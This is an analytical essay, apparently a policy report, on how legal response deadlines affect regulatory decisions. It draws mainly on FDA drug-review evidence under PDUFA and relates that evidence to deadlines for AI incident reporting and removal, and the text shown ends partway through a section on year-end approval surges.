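# Response deadlines and the oversight of fast-moving AI harms

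## What a response deadline is and how it can change a decision

A response deadline is a legally binding time limit for a regulator or company to decide, answer, report or act. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on most applications to sell new medicines within ten months, and on urgent ones within six. A company in the European Union that loses control of personal data generally has 72 hours to tell the authorities. In the United States, a website has 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the person shown in it complains. In recent years, lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have written similar limits for harm involving artificial intelligence (AI).

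Legislators like deadlines because delay can harm people. An agency that takes eight years to update a safety standard leaves people exposed in the meantime. But deadlines also sometimes rush agencies into worse decisions. Which effect matters more depends largely on the type of deadline and on a few drafting details that are easy to overlook.

### Kinds of deadline and how they differ

A *decision deadline* applies to a regulator that must approve or refuse something, such as a drug or a pesticide, before people are exposed to it. A *reporting deadline* applies to a company that must tell an authority about an incident. A *removal deadline* applies to a company that must stop or take down something already causing harm.

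For AI, the most important distinction is whether a deadline runs before or after people are exposed to a possible harm. While a regulator reviews a new drug, nobody outside the trials is taking it. A short deadline leaves less time for checking, and a long one keeps a useful drug from patients, some of whom die waiting. But if the drug turns out to be dangerous, the wait has protected everyone outside the trials. Reporting and removal deadlines start once people are already exposed. A harmful image is online, or a faulty system is giving bad advice, and more people are hurt each day that a careful investigation continues. AI laws rely mostly on these deadlines because few AI systems need a regulator's permission before release. Much of the best evidence on deadlines, however, comes from regulators deciding before release, so it applies only partly to AI.

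Two deadlines of the same kind and length can work very differently, partly because of whom they bind. A regulator is usually short of staff and has to get its facts from others, while a company has the facts but also a motive to play them down.

A deadline also has a *clock trigger*, the event that starts the time running. The date a drug application arrives is beyond dispute, but the date a company "discovers" an incident is much harder to establish. A company that must report within three days of learning about a problem has some reason to put off learning about it.

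The *default on silence* is what happens if the deadline passes without an answer. It can be approval, refusal, a penalty or nothing. *Agency Delay* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) gives two American examples. In 1984 Congress banned certain ways of disposing of hazardous waste on land unless the Environmental Protection Agency found within 32 months that a ban was unnecessary. In 1990 it required the FDA to finish its food-labelling rules within 24 months or have its draft rules become binding. Other statutes treat silence as approval, so applicants can benefit when the regulator is slow.

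The last element is the penalty for missing the deadline, which falls on whoever was late, whereas the default determines what happens to the matter itself. The penalty may be a fine, a lawsuit or a budget cut, but quite often it is only embarrassment.

### How a date lowers the bar

*The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) presents a mathematical model of how a deadline affects a decision, using a regulator's review of a drug as its running example.

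The regulator does not know how good the drug is. Evidence comes in over time: a steady signal that reflects the drug's true quality, mixed with noise, and interrupted by sudden drops when patients suffer serious side effects. As the evidence builds up, the regulator's uncertainty about quality shrinks according to

V(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

where t is the time spent on review, s is the uncertainty at the start and σ measures the noise in the evidence. Early on, each month teaches the regulator a lot. Later months teach less and less. The regulator therefore sets a bar that the evidence must reach, and the bar slopes down over time, because waiting for more information becomes less worthwhile. The regulator approves the drug the first time the evidence reaches the bar.

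Carpenter and Grimmer treat a deadline as a bonus, D, that the regulator earns only if it approves by a certain date. Before that date, the bonus lowers the bar for approval by δD, where δ is the rate at which the regulator discounts the future. Once the date passes, the bar jumps back up by the same amount.

Suppose, on an invented scale, that the regulator would normally want a score of 100 to approve a drug, but the bonus lowers this to 90 until the deadline. A drug that scores 93 the day before the deadline is approved, while one that first reaches 93 the day after has to wait until it reaches 100.

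The bonus speeds up approvals, and a bigger bonus speeds them up more. There are no approvals immediately after the deadline, because the bar goes back up and good evidence accumulates gradually. A drug that just missed the lowered bar needs time to reach the restored one. The regulator also makes more wrong approvals, or at least no fewer, because every drug that passes with a small bonus also passes with a large one, along with extra drugs, some of which are bad.

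This also explains why decisions pile up just before a deadline, a pattern known as *bunching*. The bonus is worth nearly as much on the last day as it was a month earlier, so a regulator who is unsure about a file has reason to keep collecting evidence until the date is close and then approve if the file clears the lower bar. The FDA's approval times for urgent drugs follow this pattern, with a spike at six months.

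Carpenter and Grimmer take the bonus as given, but it likely arises because anyone can see a missed deadline on the day it happens, while a poor decision may take years to show. Even then, nobody can be sure that another month of review would have caught the problem. Officials feel the consequences of lateness, which Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, lists as lawsuits, bad press and damage to careers. The usual public measure of performance, the *on-time rate*, is the share of cases answered within the deadline. It makes the imbalance worse because it counts careless and careful answers alike.

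Deadlines are hard to set well because Congress can choose the date but not how much officials will mind missing it, which is what matters in the model. With the date fixed at 26 time units, Carpenter and Grimmer's simulations gave an average approval time of 75.8 units when the bonus for meeting the deadline was 0.5, and 11.4 units when it was 10. The rate of wrong approvals hardly changed when the bonus was small, rose steeply as the bonus went from 11 to 13, and then levelled off. A legislator who saw no loss of quality under a mild deadline could easily draw the wrong conclusion about a harsh one. Deadlines can also make timing less predictable, because officials rush some cases to beat the date and have less reason to hurry with the ones that miss it.

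The model gives a bonus only for approvals, but many real deadlines can be met with any answer. The FDA's goal, for example, is to act on an application, which includes turning it down. An official with a doubtful file can therefore meet the date by saying no, and haste may produce wrong refusals instead of wrong approvals. The model also follows one case at a time, so it leaves out the other files that a rushed case delays. Carpenter and Grimmer say they have not shown that deadlines are harmful on balance. The lower bar lets good drugs through sooner as well as bad ones, and the gain from the good ones may be larger.

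The model doesn't cover companies reporting incidents, but they may face a similar temptation. If the law rewards filing within 72 hours and nobody evaluates the quality of the report, a company is likely to lower its standard for an adequate report as the deadline approaches.

### What a fixed date adds

Without a specific deadline, government agencies can delay action for years. US agencies must still act "within a reasonable time", but courts have read those words generously, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the 1984 case that set the usual test, a court let a five-year delay by the telecommunications regulator stand, largely because the regulator assured the court that it was moving quickly. In 2009 the EPA agreed to revisit its limits on lead dust in homes, after new evidence that lead was more dangerous to children than scientists had thought. Eight years later it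 had still proposed nothing. After advocacy groups sued, a court ordered the agency to make a proposal within 90 days.

A statutory deadline makes such a suit much easier to win, since the plaintiff no longer has to argue about what is reasonable. This may be the most dependable benefit of a deadline, because it gives people outside the agency something definite to enforce. The plaintiff can still lose, however. Some federal appeals courts hold that a judge must order a late agency to act, but the appeals court in Washington, D.C., still weighs the circumstances. In 1991 it declined to help a maker of generic drugs although the FDA had repeatedly missed a 180-day deadline, because the FDA was behind on all such applications and an order would have moved one company to the front of the queue and the others back.

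Deadlines force agencies to set priorities by moving work with a due date ahead of other work. The FDA habitually missed its deadlines, for example, but it substantially met the one in the food-labelling law of 1990, when its own draft rules were about to become binding. The case study that the Congressional Research Service cites for this success also found that the agency neglected other duties, passed decisions down to junior staff and arguably had too little time for some of the scientific questions.

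Whether a deadline helps depends largely on why the agency was slow. If its leaders dislike the law, or if the industry has too much influence over them, a firm date with a real penalty is the right remedy. If the agency is simply short of people, the same date takes them away from other work. Wu similarly argues that penalties work best when Congress suspects the agency of shirking and the agency has the resources to comply. The financial reforms that Congress passed after the 2008 crisis called for more than 400 new rules, many of them on very short deadlines. By May 2023 agencies had written 224. Critics blamed the agencies, while the agencies and some legislators blamed the deadlines.

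### Evidence from American rulemaking

For a long time, nobody had measured how often US agencies faced deadlines or what effect the deadlines had. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) assembled data on federal rulemakings from the late 1980s to 2003. About 8% had a statutory deadline, and the EPA faced more of these than any other agency. The average rulemaking took 511 days. A deadline shortened the process by around 100 days on average, about a fifth, though the reduction was modest for many agencies.

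The agencies met only 27% of their deadlines. On average, they finished rules 386 days after the date Congress had set, and the most significant rules 508 days after. Bertelli and Doherty (2019) point out in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* that agencies never issue some of the rules Congress demands. Most of these deadlines had no automatic consequence, so it is not surprising that they sped agencies up, but usually without getting the rule out on time.

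The 100-day figure may be biased, because Congress does not set deadlines at random. Gersen and O'Connell found that deadlines tend to fall on the more important rules. *A Race for the Regs*, which covers laws passed from 1995 to 2014, adds that Congress imposes more of them when one party controls both the legislature and the presidency. These patterns can create a *selection effect*, a difference in outcomes that comes from which cases got a deadline, or which ones an agency decided at the deadline, rather than from the deadline itself. The bias could run in either direction. Important rules are often complicated and slow, which would hide part of a deadline's effect. But rules that a friendly president also wants would probably have moved quickly without a deadline, which would make its effect look larger than it is.

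The effect of deadlines on quality is harder to establish. Gersen and O'Connell found that rules with deadlines were more likely to be issued as interim final rules. Normally an agency publishes a proposal and considers public comments before it issues a binding rule. An interim final rule is binding from the start, and the comments come afterwards. Agencies may do this if they have "good cause". A deadline is not enough by itself, but courts have accepted it as good cause when the deadline was very tight and the statute was complicated.

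Agencies that issue rules by fast procedures still ask for comments, but the comments can come late. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed major rules issued this way between 2013 and 2025. It found that agencies had requested comments on 99% of the interim final rules and received some on 94%. However, the GW Regulatory Studies Center, a research centre at George Washington University, notes an argument from legal scholars that an agency already enforcing a rule will be reluctant to change it. If they are right, asking for comments late saves the agency time but leaves the comments of little use, even when participation rates are high.

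Porat, in *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations*, describes a more direct attempt to measure quality. Shapiro and Morrall scored about a decade of the EPA's cost-benefit studies of its own rules. Scores were higher when the agency had more time for the analysis and when the White House office that checks such work had more time to review it. This is a correlation from one agency, but its direction is what one would expect.

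### Acting early or acting late

All of this evidence concerns officials who decide before a product reaches people or a rule takes effect. When harm is already under way, the assessment also has to count the harm done while officials wait. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that a faulty AI service is harming 20 people a day. The company can act on day 1, when it understands little and has a 30% chance of doing the wrong thing, or on day 10, when the chance is down to 10%. A wrong action might be switching off a service that many people rely on when the fault lies somewhere else. Say that it costs as much as harm to 500 people. The expected cost of each choice is the harm up to the day of action plus the chance of error times 500:

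Acting on day 1: (1 × 20) + (0.30 × 500) = 170

Acting on day 10: (10 × 20) + (0.10 × 500) = 250

Acting early is better, even though it goes wrong three times as often. Now let the service harm only 5 people a day:

Acting on day 1: (1 × 5) + (0.30 × 500) = 155

Acting on day 10: (10 × 5) + (0.10 × 500) = 100

The ranking of the two options has reversed. If r is the number of people harmed each day, the two totals are equal when r + 150 = 10r + 50, so 9r = 100 and r is about 11. Above this break-even rate the company should act at once, and below it the company should investigate first. More generally, the break-even rate is the drop in the chance of error, times the harm from an error, divided by the extra days the investigation takes.

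The example assumes that harm stops on the day the company acts, even if it does the wrong thing. This assumption favors acting quickly. If a wrong action leaves the harm running for another 20 days, the break-even rate rises from 11 people a day to 20, because the people harmed during those days now count against a hurried decision.

It also assumes that mistakes cause large losses. If the company can easily undo its action, for example by pausing a feature instead of deleting it, and an error causes a loss of only 100, the break-even rate falls to about 2 people a day. The same reasoning favours short deadlines for reports, since a company can easily correct a mistaken report a week later. But a report reduces harm only if someone at the authority or inside the company acts sooner because of it.

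A legislator has to set the deadline before anyone knows how many people a given incident will hurt each day. Unless the law ties the time allowed to the severity of the harm, the deadline will be too long for some incidents and too short for others.

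## The FDA's review clock and the safety of approved drugs

The FDA's drug reviews are useful for studying how decision deadlines affect quality, because when the agency approves a dangerous drug, a warning or withdrawal often follows some years later. Researchers can therefore check whether drugs approved at the last minute had safety problems more often than the rest. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who built the bonus model with Justin Grimmer, led a team that made this comparison in 2008. The FDA has disputed the result since the week it came out.

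### Fees in exchange for speed

In 1991 the FDA took an average of 33 months to review a new drug, according to *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (KFF Health News, 2008). Critics complained about the wait, which cost companies sales and left patients without treatment. Few accused the agency of turning down good drugs.

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), drug companies agreed to pay the FDA fees, which the agency spent on more reviewers. In return, the FDA promised to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six. A drug gets priority review if patients have no satisfactory alternative or if it improves significantly on what they have. The Act expires every five years unless Congress renews it. The 1997 renewal cut the standard goal to ten months, and *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug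 Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) describes how the agency phased it in, from 30% of applications in 1999 to 90% in 2002. The FDA ran well ahead of that schedule, deciding 51% within ten months by June 2000.

These goals are looser than most deadlines. The FDA commits to them in a letter that accompanies the Act, but no law obliges it to decide any given application on time. If the date passes, the application stays under review. The penalty falls on the agency as a whole, because Congress could let the fees lapse if the FDA kept missing its goals. By 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs, so this was a serious threat even if nobody expected Congress to carry it out.

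The goals also reward the FDA only for answering by the deadline. As Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues point out, the agency gets no credit for finishing a review in three months instead of ten, and it can let an occasional review take two years, since it only has to answer 90% of applications on time. An application that has missed its deadline can no longer count toward that 90%.

### What counts as a mistake

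Researchers mostly judge the quality of approvals by counting new black-box warnings and safety withdrawals. A black-box warning is a notice inside a black border on a drug's label about side effects that can kill or seriously injure. According to *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings*, the FDA introduced these warnings in 1979 and can require one on plausible evidence, without proof that the drug caused the harm. A safety withdrawal takes a drug off the market because its risks cannot be managed well enough. A warning added years after approval might mean that reviewers missed a risk, so researchers don't hold warnings on the original label against them.

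Some side effects are too rare to show up before approval, so a safety warning added later may not mean that reviewers missed something. Suppose that a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000 and that a company tests its drug on 3,000 people. The chance that the trials contain no case is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74%. If they contain none, reviewers would find no case however long they had. The number of late warnings also depends on how many people take a drug, how closely doctors watch them, and when the FDA decides to add a warning. The total is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the reviewers' work. Comparing drugs that the FDA approved at the deadline with drugs that it approved at other times is more informative, provided that the two groups were alike to begin with.

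### The 2008 study

Carpenter published this comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, both of Harvard Medical School. They studied 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, including 97 that it approved in the last two months before the deadline. Of those 97, 14% later had a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or a new black-box warning, compared with 3% of the other 216.

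The FDA replied that its own database gave different approval times for some of the drugs. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation at the agency, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. A spokesman added that managers had permission to miss a deadline if they needed to, but they had received that permission only earlier that year, after all the approvals in the study. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, set out the agency's objections in a letter to the journal.

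In July 2008 Carpenter released his raw data and a 151-page memo in which he admitted missing four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's records had missed "a whole bunch" too. According to *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* (KFF Health News, 2008), his new numbers showed severe problems in 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others.

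The gap survived the revision, but it rests on little data. In the original study 21 drugs had gone wrong, 14 of them from the deadline group. The corrected percentages work out to about 13 of 88 drugs in the deadline group and 11 of 226 in the other, or about 24 altogether. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, because of a wrong date for example, the gap would narrow to 10.7% (9 of 84) against 6.5% (15 of 230). Such errors were a real possibility, since the deadline group shrank by nine drugs between the two versions although the total hardly changed.

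### The pile moves with the deadline

Four years later, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) published a larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first examined the timing of approvals, using 1,034 drugs that the FDA had approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved that month. They adjusted for the number of staff at the FDA's drug centre and for the 50 largest companies, so that the effects of more reviewers or more experienced applicants would not be mistaken for an effect of the deadline.

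For priority drugs, the chance of approval in the sixth month was about 17 times as high after the Act as before it. The ratio was only 2.1 for the fourth month and 1.5 for the eighth, which gives the eightfold jump and nearly twelvefold fall that the team reports around the six-month date. Before 1992, the sixth month was, if anything, a slow one for approvals.

Standard drugs are an even better test because their deadline changed. While the goal was 12 months, the ratio was 11.7 for the twelfth month and 0.4 for the tenth. After Congress cut the goal to ten months, the ratio for the tenth month rose to 7.8 and the ratio for the twelfth fell to 3.8. It is hard to think of anything except the deadline that would move the peak this way. Better drugs, more staff or friendlier management could speed up reviews in general, but they would not specifically shift the busiest month from the twelfth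 to the tenth.

Approvals continued after the deadline, although the bonus model predicts that they stop completely. The ratio for priority drugs was still 11.1 in the seventh month, perhaps because some decisions slipped by a few days. It fell in the eighth month and rose again to 9.7 in the ninth. Standard drugs under the ten-month goal had a similar rise in the thirteenth month. Both rises came three months after the deadline. The FDA may extend a goal by three months when a company submits a major amendment late in the review, so it was probably meeting a second deadline for many of these drugs.

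The team counted only approvals, partly because the FDA did not publish consistent data on the applications it rejected. The study therefore misses any good drugs that the FDA rejected in a hurry. Drug companies think there are quite a few. In *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), the country's largest business lobby complains that the FDA sends too many refusal letters for drugs that it later approves. But the Chamber attributes a large share of these letters to factory problems, which a longer review of the clinical data would not fix.

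### How much riskier were the deadline approvals?

To study safety, Carpenter and colleagues used 337 drugs that companies submitted between 1993 and 2006. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with all other approved drugs, adjusting for the disease, the year, the company's experience, the number of drugs already on the market for the same disease, and whether the drug had priority review.

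They report most results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of ordinary drugs get a late black-box warning, their odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by the study's odds ratio of 3.27 gives odds of 0.172 for the deadline drugs, which is a chance of about 15%.

The uncertainty around that figure matters as much as the figure itself. The statistical model produces a coefficient b, the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, together with a standard error (SE). The usual 95% confidence interval is

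exp(b − 1.96 × SE) to exp(b + 1.96 × SE)

For black-box warnings b is 1.18 and the standard error 0.50, so the interval runs from exp(0.20) to exp(2.16), or from 1.2 to 8.7. The same calculation for the other outcomes gives:

| Later event | Drugs in the sample | Estimated ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 337 | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Safety withdrawal | 337 | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
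| Safety alerts (ratio of rates) | 247 | 1.70 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Company stops selling a dosage form | 337 | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

If the ordinary rate of late warnings is 5%, the first interval means that the rate for deadline drugs could be anywhere from 6% to 31%. A rate of 6% would hardly justify changing the law, while 31% would be a scandal. The sevenfold figure for withdrawals is even less exact, and quoting it without its interval would be a mistake.

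The intervals are wide because so few drugs went wrong. In a simple comparison of two groups, the standard error of the logged odds ratio is the square root of 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d, where a, b, c and d are the numbers of bad and good outcomes in each group. With the corrected 2008 figures, this is the square root of 1/13 + 1/75 + 1/11 + 1/215, or 0.43. The two fractions for the drugs that went wrong make up 90% of the sum. Adding hundreds of safe drugs to the sample would barely narrow the interval, and the number of unsafe drugs grows by only a few a year.

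The team reran the analysis in several ways, including comparisons of drugs matched on other characteristics. The size of the effect varied, but no check produced a significant result in the opposite direction.

### The last weeks of a review

If the effect is real, a plausible explanation is that the FDA leaves some of its most important safety work until the end of a review. In a 2003 survey by the Inspector General of the US health department, FDA staff worried about having too little time to debate applications. The inspectors reported a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". The label tells doctors who should not take the drug, which side effects to look for and what to avoid combining it with. If reviewers rush the label, the FDA may approve a good drug with bad instructions and correct them years later with a black-box warning.

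The FDA can also ask a committee of outside experts for advice before it decides. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under the deadlines were significantly less likely than earlier drugs to go to a committee. Among the drugs with deadlines, those approved in the last two months before the deadline seemed less likely to have had a committee review than the others, but the difference was significant in only one of two models. Of 26 committee meetings on new drugs in 2008, all discussed the label, two of them only in passing.

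This evidence does not prove that rushed labels caused the later warnings, and the team says it did not test the idea. Committee use could have fallen after 1992 for other reasons, such as the FDA having more experts of its own. But if rushed labels were the cause, the FDA could address the problem by starting on the label earlier, without lengthening the whole review.

### The FDA economists' reply

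In *Time Enough for Safety*, a response to the 2012 paper, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the paper's data contain clear errors and that it leaves out obvious factors that could explain the result. When they corrected the data and added those factors, the link between deadlines and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

FDA staff then ran their own study on the agency's internal database. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, examined 219 drugs submitted from late 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received a new black-box warning. The timing of the review made no detectable difference, but priority drugs were 3.5 times as likely as the others to get a late warning.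 RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation, quotes the researchers' explanation that for serious diseases "a greater degree of inherent risk is medically acceptable."

The FDA's economists had an obvious interest in clearing their employer, but they also had the best records, and the errors that Carpenter admitted in 2008 give some weight to their complaint about his data. Their null result is weaker than it sounds, though, for the same reason that Carpenter's positive result is. If a quarter of the 219 drugs were deadline approvals, the formula above gives a standard error of about 0.45, because there were only 30 late warnings to divide between the groups. An odds ratio would then have to reach roughly 2.4 to be significant, so a study of this size would usually miss a doubling of the risk at the deadline.

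A third group, not involved in the dispute, got a result closer to Carpenter's. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They also counted the FDA's public safety communications, which brought the total to 123 events and made their estimate more precise. Drugs approved close to the deadline had 1.90 times as many events as the others (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). That group included 52 drugs, according to a BMJ summary.

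But the same researchers found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest, a ratio of 0.46. This is some evidence against the idea that speed is dangerous in itself, and it complicates the result on deadlines. A priority drug approved on its six-month date has been reviewed for about 183 days, so it counts as both a deadline approval and a short review. Multiplying the ratios gives 1.90 × 0.46, or about 0.87, which would make such a drug no riskier than one in neither group. If that is right, the added risk is mainly in standard drugs whose reviews took nearly all of their ten months. However, Carpenter's 2012 team found that the effect on warnings and withdrawals was about the same for priority and standard drugs.

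Other researchers have studied whether shorter reviews lead to more harm, without considering the deadline. Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do faster food and drug administration drug reviews adversely affect patient safety?*, found no link between review time and serious side effects after adjusting for other factors. Mary Olson, an economist at Tulane University, did find one, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by a US health research agency. Neither result settles the argument about deadlines, because Carpenter would expect a standard drug approved in its tenth month to be more likely to have been rushed than one approved in its fifth, even though its review was longer.

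### Difficult files finish last

The hardest objection to Carpenter's result is that it may reflect a selection effect, even if the data are correct. Reviewers finish clean applications early and argue about doubtful ones until the deadline. The drugs approved in the last weeks before the deadline might therefore have caused just as many safety problems after another six months of review.

Selection alone could produce numbers like those of 2008. Suppose the FDA reviews 100 drugs, of which 70 are straightforward and carry a 3% risk of serious trouble, while 30 are difficult and carry a 15% risk. If it approves all the straightforward drugs early and all the difficult ones in the last two months, a researcher would find problems with 15% of the deadline drugs and 3% of the others, even though the deadline did no harm in this example.

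Adjusting for the disease, the company and priority status helps only if those things capture what made an application difficult to review. Much of that difficulty comes from details that reviewers notice but no database records, such as an odd lab result or a trial that was slightly too small.

The most difficult applications should be the ones that miss the deadline, so if difficulty were the whole explanation, drugs approved just after the deadline should do at least as badly as drugs approved just before it. Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues report that drugs approved just before the deadline had substantially different histories after approval from drugs approved after it or very early. This is some evidence that the extra time helped, but it is not conclusive. A late drug has often been refused once and resubmitted, and the company may have fixed what worried the reviewers before applying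 again.

Carpenter told reporters in 2008 that "you can't point to any single case" and say that two more months would have made the difference. The deadline's effect on approval timing seems beyond reasonable doubt, and the FDA economists object to the safety findings, not the timing findings. Deadline drugs probably had more safety problems, since independent researchers also found this, but the increase was more likely around twofold than sevenfold. It is still unknown how much of the increase the deadline caused.

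### What patients gained

Even if the deadline caused some of the harm, it also brought good drugs to patients sooner. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to weigh the two in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*. Using drug sales and review times, they estimated that faster approval was worth a total of $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies, which they considered equivalent to saving 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

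They estimated the harm using deliberately harsh assumptions, blaming the Act for every drug submitted in its first ten years and later withdrawn for safety reasons, and assuming that none of those drugs had helped anyone. This gave a loss of at most about 56,000 years of life, well below the gain. In a related paper, *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, Philipson and Sun (2007) put the benefit at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, so even the lowest benefit slightly exceeds the highest cost.

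The weak point is the count of deaths, which came from reports of suspected side effects that patients, doctors and companies send to the FDA. Most side effects are never reported. For example, the FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The voluntary reports linked Vioxx to 1,349 deaths. David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and colleagues estimated from the medical records of patients in California that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 serious cases of heart disease in the United States, 44% of them fatal. Another FDA official dismissed these figures, saying the model relied on too many assumptions. If the lower estimate is right, Vioxx killed about 38,700 people. Philipson and colleagues assumed that each death cost 16.2 years of life, which would make the loss about 627,000 years, more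 than twice their highest estimate of the gain from the whole Act.

The FDA might have approved Vioxx without the Act, so it would be wrong to attribute all of this loss to the Act. The gains of 140,000 and 310,000 years are 22% and 49% of the 627,000 years lost. If the chance that the Act was responsible for the approval is higher than these percentages, Vioxx alone cancels the Act's benefit.

Whether the deadline was to blame for the harm from Vioxx depends on how long the review would otherwise have taken. Merck applied in late 1998, and the first large trial to link the drug clearly to heart attacks reported its results in 2000. Two extra months of review would have changed nothing. But at its 1991 pace, the FDA would still have been reviewing the drug when the results came in, and millions of people would not yet have been taking it. Even then the agency might have approved Vioxx, since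 it left the drug on sale for four years after seeing the trial. The case is therefore weak evidence against the deadline, but stronger evidence for slow review than one might expect.

### Did the money or the deadline do it?

All of these estimates of costs and benefits are for the Act as a whole, which introduced fees and deadlines together. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and an agency that more than doubles its staff will review drugs faster even without a deadline, and probably better. The average review shortened from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, but nobody can say how much of that reduction came from the fees and how much from the deadlines.

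The cause of the bunching is clearer. Extra staff would, if anything, spread approvals more evenly, so the peaks at six, ten and twelve months must come from the deadlines. This suggests that the fees may account for much of the speed and the deadlines for much of the last-minute rush. Carpenter takes roughly this view. He told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that safety might improve with a more flexible system that relied on "stable growth in FDA resources".

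However, the FDA probably could not have had the fees without the deadlines. Companies agreed to pay because the FDA promised them answers by a certain date, and Congress had not been willing to pay for the reviewers itself.

Congress did set a deadline without money in 2007, when it gave the FDA 180 days to answer petitions from brand-name drug companies. Legislators suspected the companies of filing these petitions to delay cheaper generic versions of their drugs. Unlike the deadline on new drugs, which came with reviewers to meet it, this one came with no extra staff. The commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, warned that the agency would have to move people from other work and might fail at its existing duties.

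### The renewal due in 2027

The Act still sets the pace of drug approval more than three decades later. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce puts the median approval time at 12 months for standard drugs and eight for priority drugs. These times are two months longer than the review goals because, since 2012, the clock for most new drugs has started only after a 60-day check that the application is complete. The Chamber adds that about 70% of new medicines now reach American patients first, while in 1992 about 70% reached patients elsewhere first. It credits the Act for this change, though high American prices also give companies a good reason to launch there first.

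The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires at the end of September 2027. The agency finished negotiating the next five-year agreement with the industry in the spring of 2026 and published the proposed commitments in August. Congress still has to pass the renewal and can change the terms (Holland & Knight, 2026). In November an FDA official said that the midterm elections were unlikely to interfere with the renewal, according to *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* (RAPS, 2026).

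The proposal keeps the existing review times, according to *PDUFA VIII*, a summary by MichBio, a trade group for Michigan biotechnology companies. But several changes address the end of the review, where Carpenter and the Inspector General both found problems. The FDA would comment on a drug's label one to two months before the goal date, and it would have to be more open about its late requests for information. It could also extend the goal date once at its own discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

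The extension is the more interesting change for anyone worried about rushed approvals. At present a reviewer with doubts in the last week can approve the drug, refuse it or miss the goal. An extension would be a fourth option that does not hurt the on-time rate. It would help most if the FDA saved it for difficult applications. If the agency used it routinely, approvals would probably cluster at the later date. The earlier comments on labels also have a drawback, because reviewers must settle their view of a drug's risks a month or two sooner in a review that is no longer than before.

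## Year-end approval surges and the FDA's one-to-two-month reviews

The FDA's difficult drug applications tend to finish near the review deadline, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra risk in last-minute approvals comes from the deadline itself. 31 December, by contrast, falls early in some reviews and late in others. If regulators also hurry before the end of the year, the drugs they approve then should be a more representative sample, and the hurry becomes a more plausible cause of any safety gap.

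### A surge that no law asks for

In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) looked for such a rush in 3,312 FDA approvals from January 1980 to September 2016. They also examined 4,871 approvals up to June 2014 by regulators in the EU and some of its member states, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea.

If approvals were spread evenly, each month would have about 8% of them. December had 15.07% in the United States and 21.06% elsewhere, or 18.64% overall. Approvals also rose at the end of every month. The FDA approved 45.5% more drugs from the 21st onwards than in either of the earlier ten-day periods, and the other regulators approved 50.5% more. The last period is slightly longer, but that explains only about four percentage points of the difference.

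Approvals also rose before national holidays. The FDA issued more approvals than usual in the week before Thanksgiving, while regulators abroad did not. Approvals rose in China, Japan and South Korea in the week before Lunar New Year, but not in Europe or the United States. The Lunar New Year rise is only marginally significant, perhaps partly because Japan has celebrated the new year on 1 January since the 1870s.

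Formal targets cannot explain these peaks. The targets of ten months at the FDA, 210 days in the EU and 360 days in Japan all run from the application, and none of the regulators has a quota for the calendar year. The FDA reports its output for a fiscal year that ends in September, so a quota would produce a rush then. Cohen and colleagues suggest that officials like to finish pending work before a new period starts. Part of the explanation may simply be that a reviewer who doesn't finish before a holiday must return to the file weeks later.

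Officials trying to finish pending work by the end of the year could refuse drugs instead of approving them. Cohen and colleagues think officials lean towards approval because the number of approvals is public and FDA commissioners boast about it, while nobody sees the harm that a refusal prevented. Companies and patient groups also protest immediately against refusals. But the researchers had no dates for refusals, so they could not check whether those also rise in December.

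### Were the December drugs less safe?

To compare safety, the team counted the reports of suspected side effects that doctors, patients and companies sent to the American and European authorities. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than drugs for the same disease approved in the same year.

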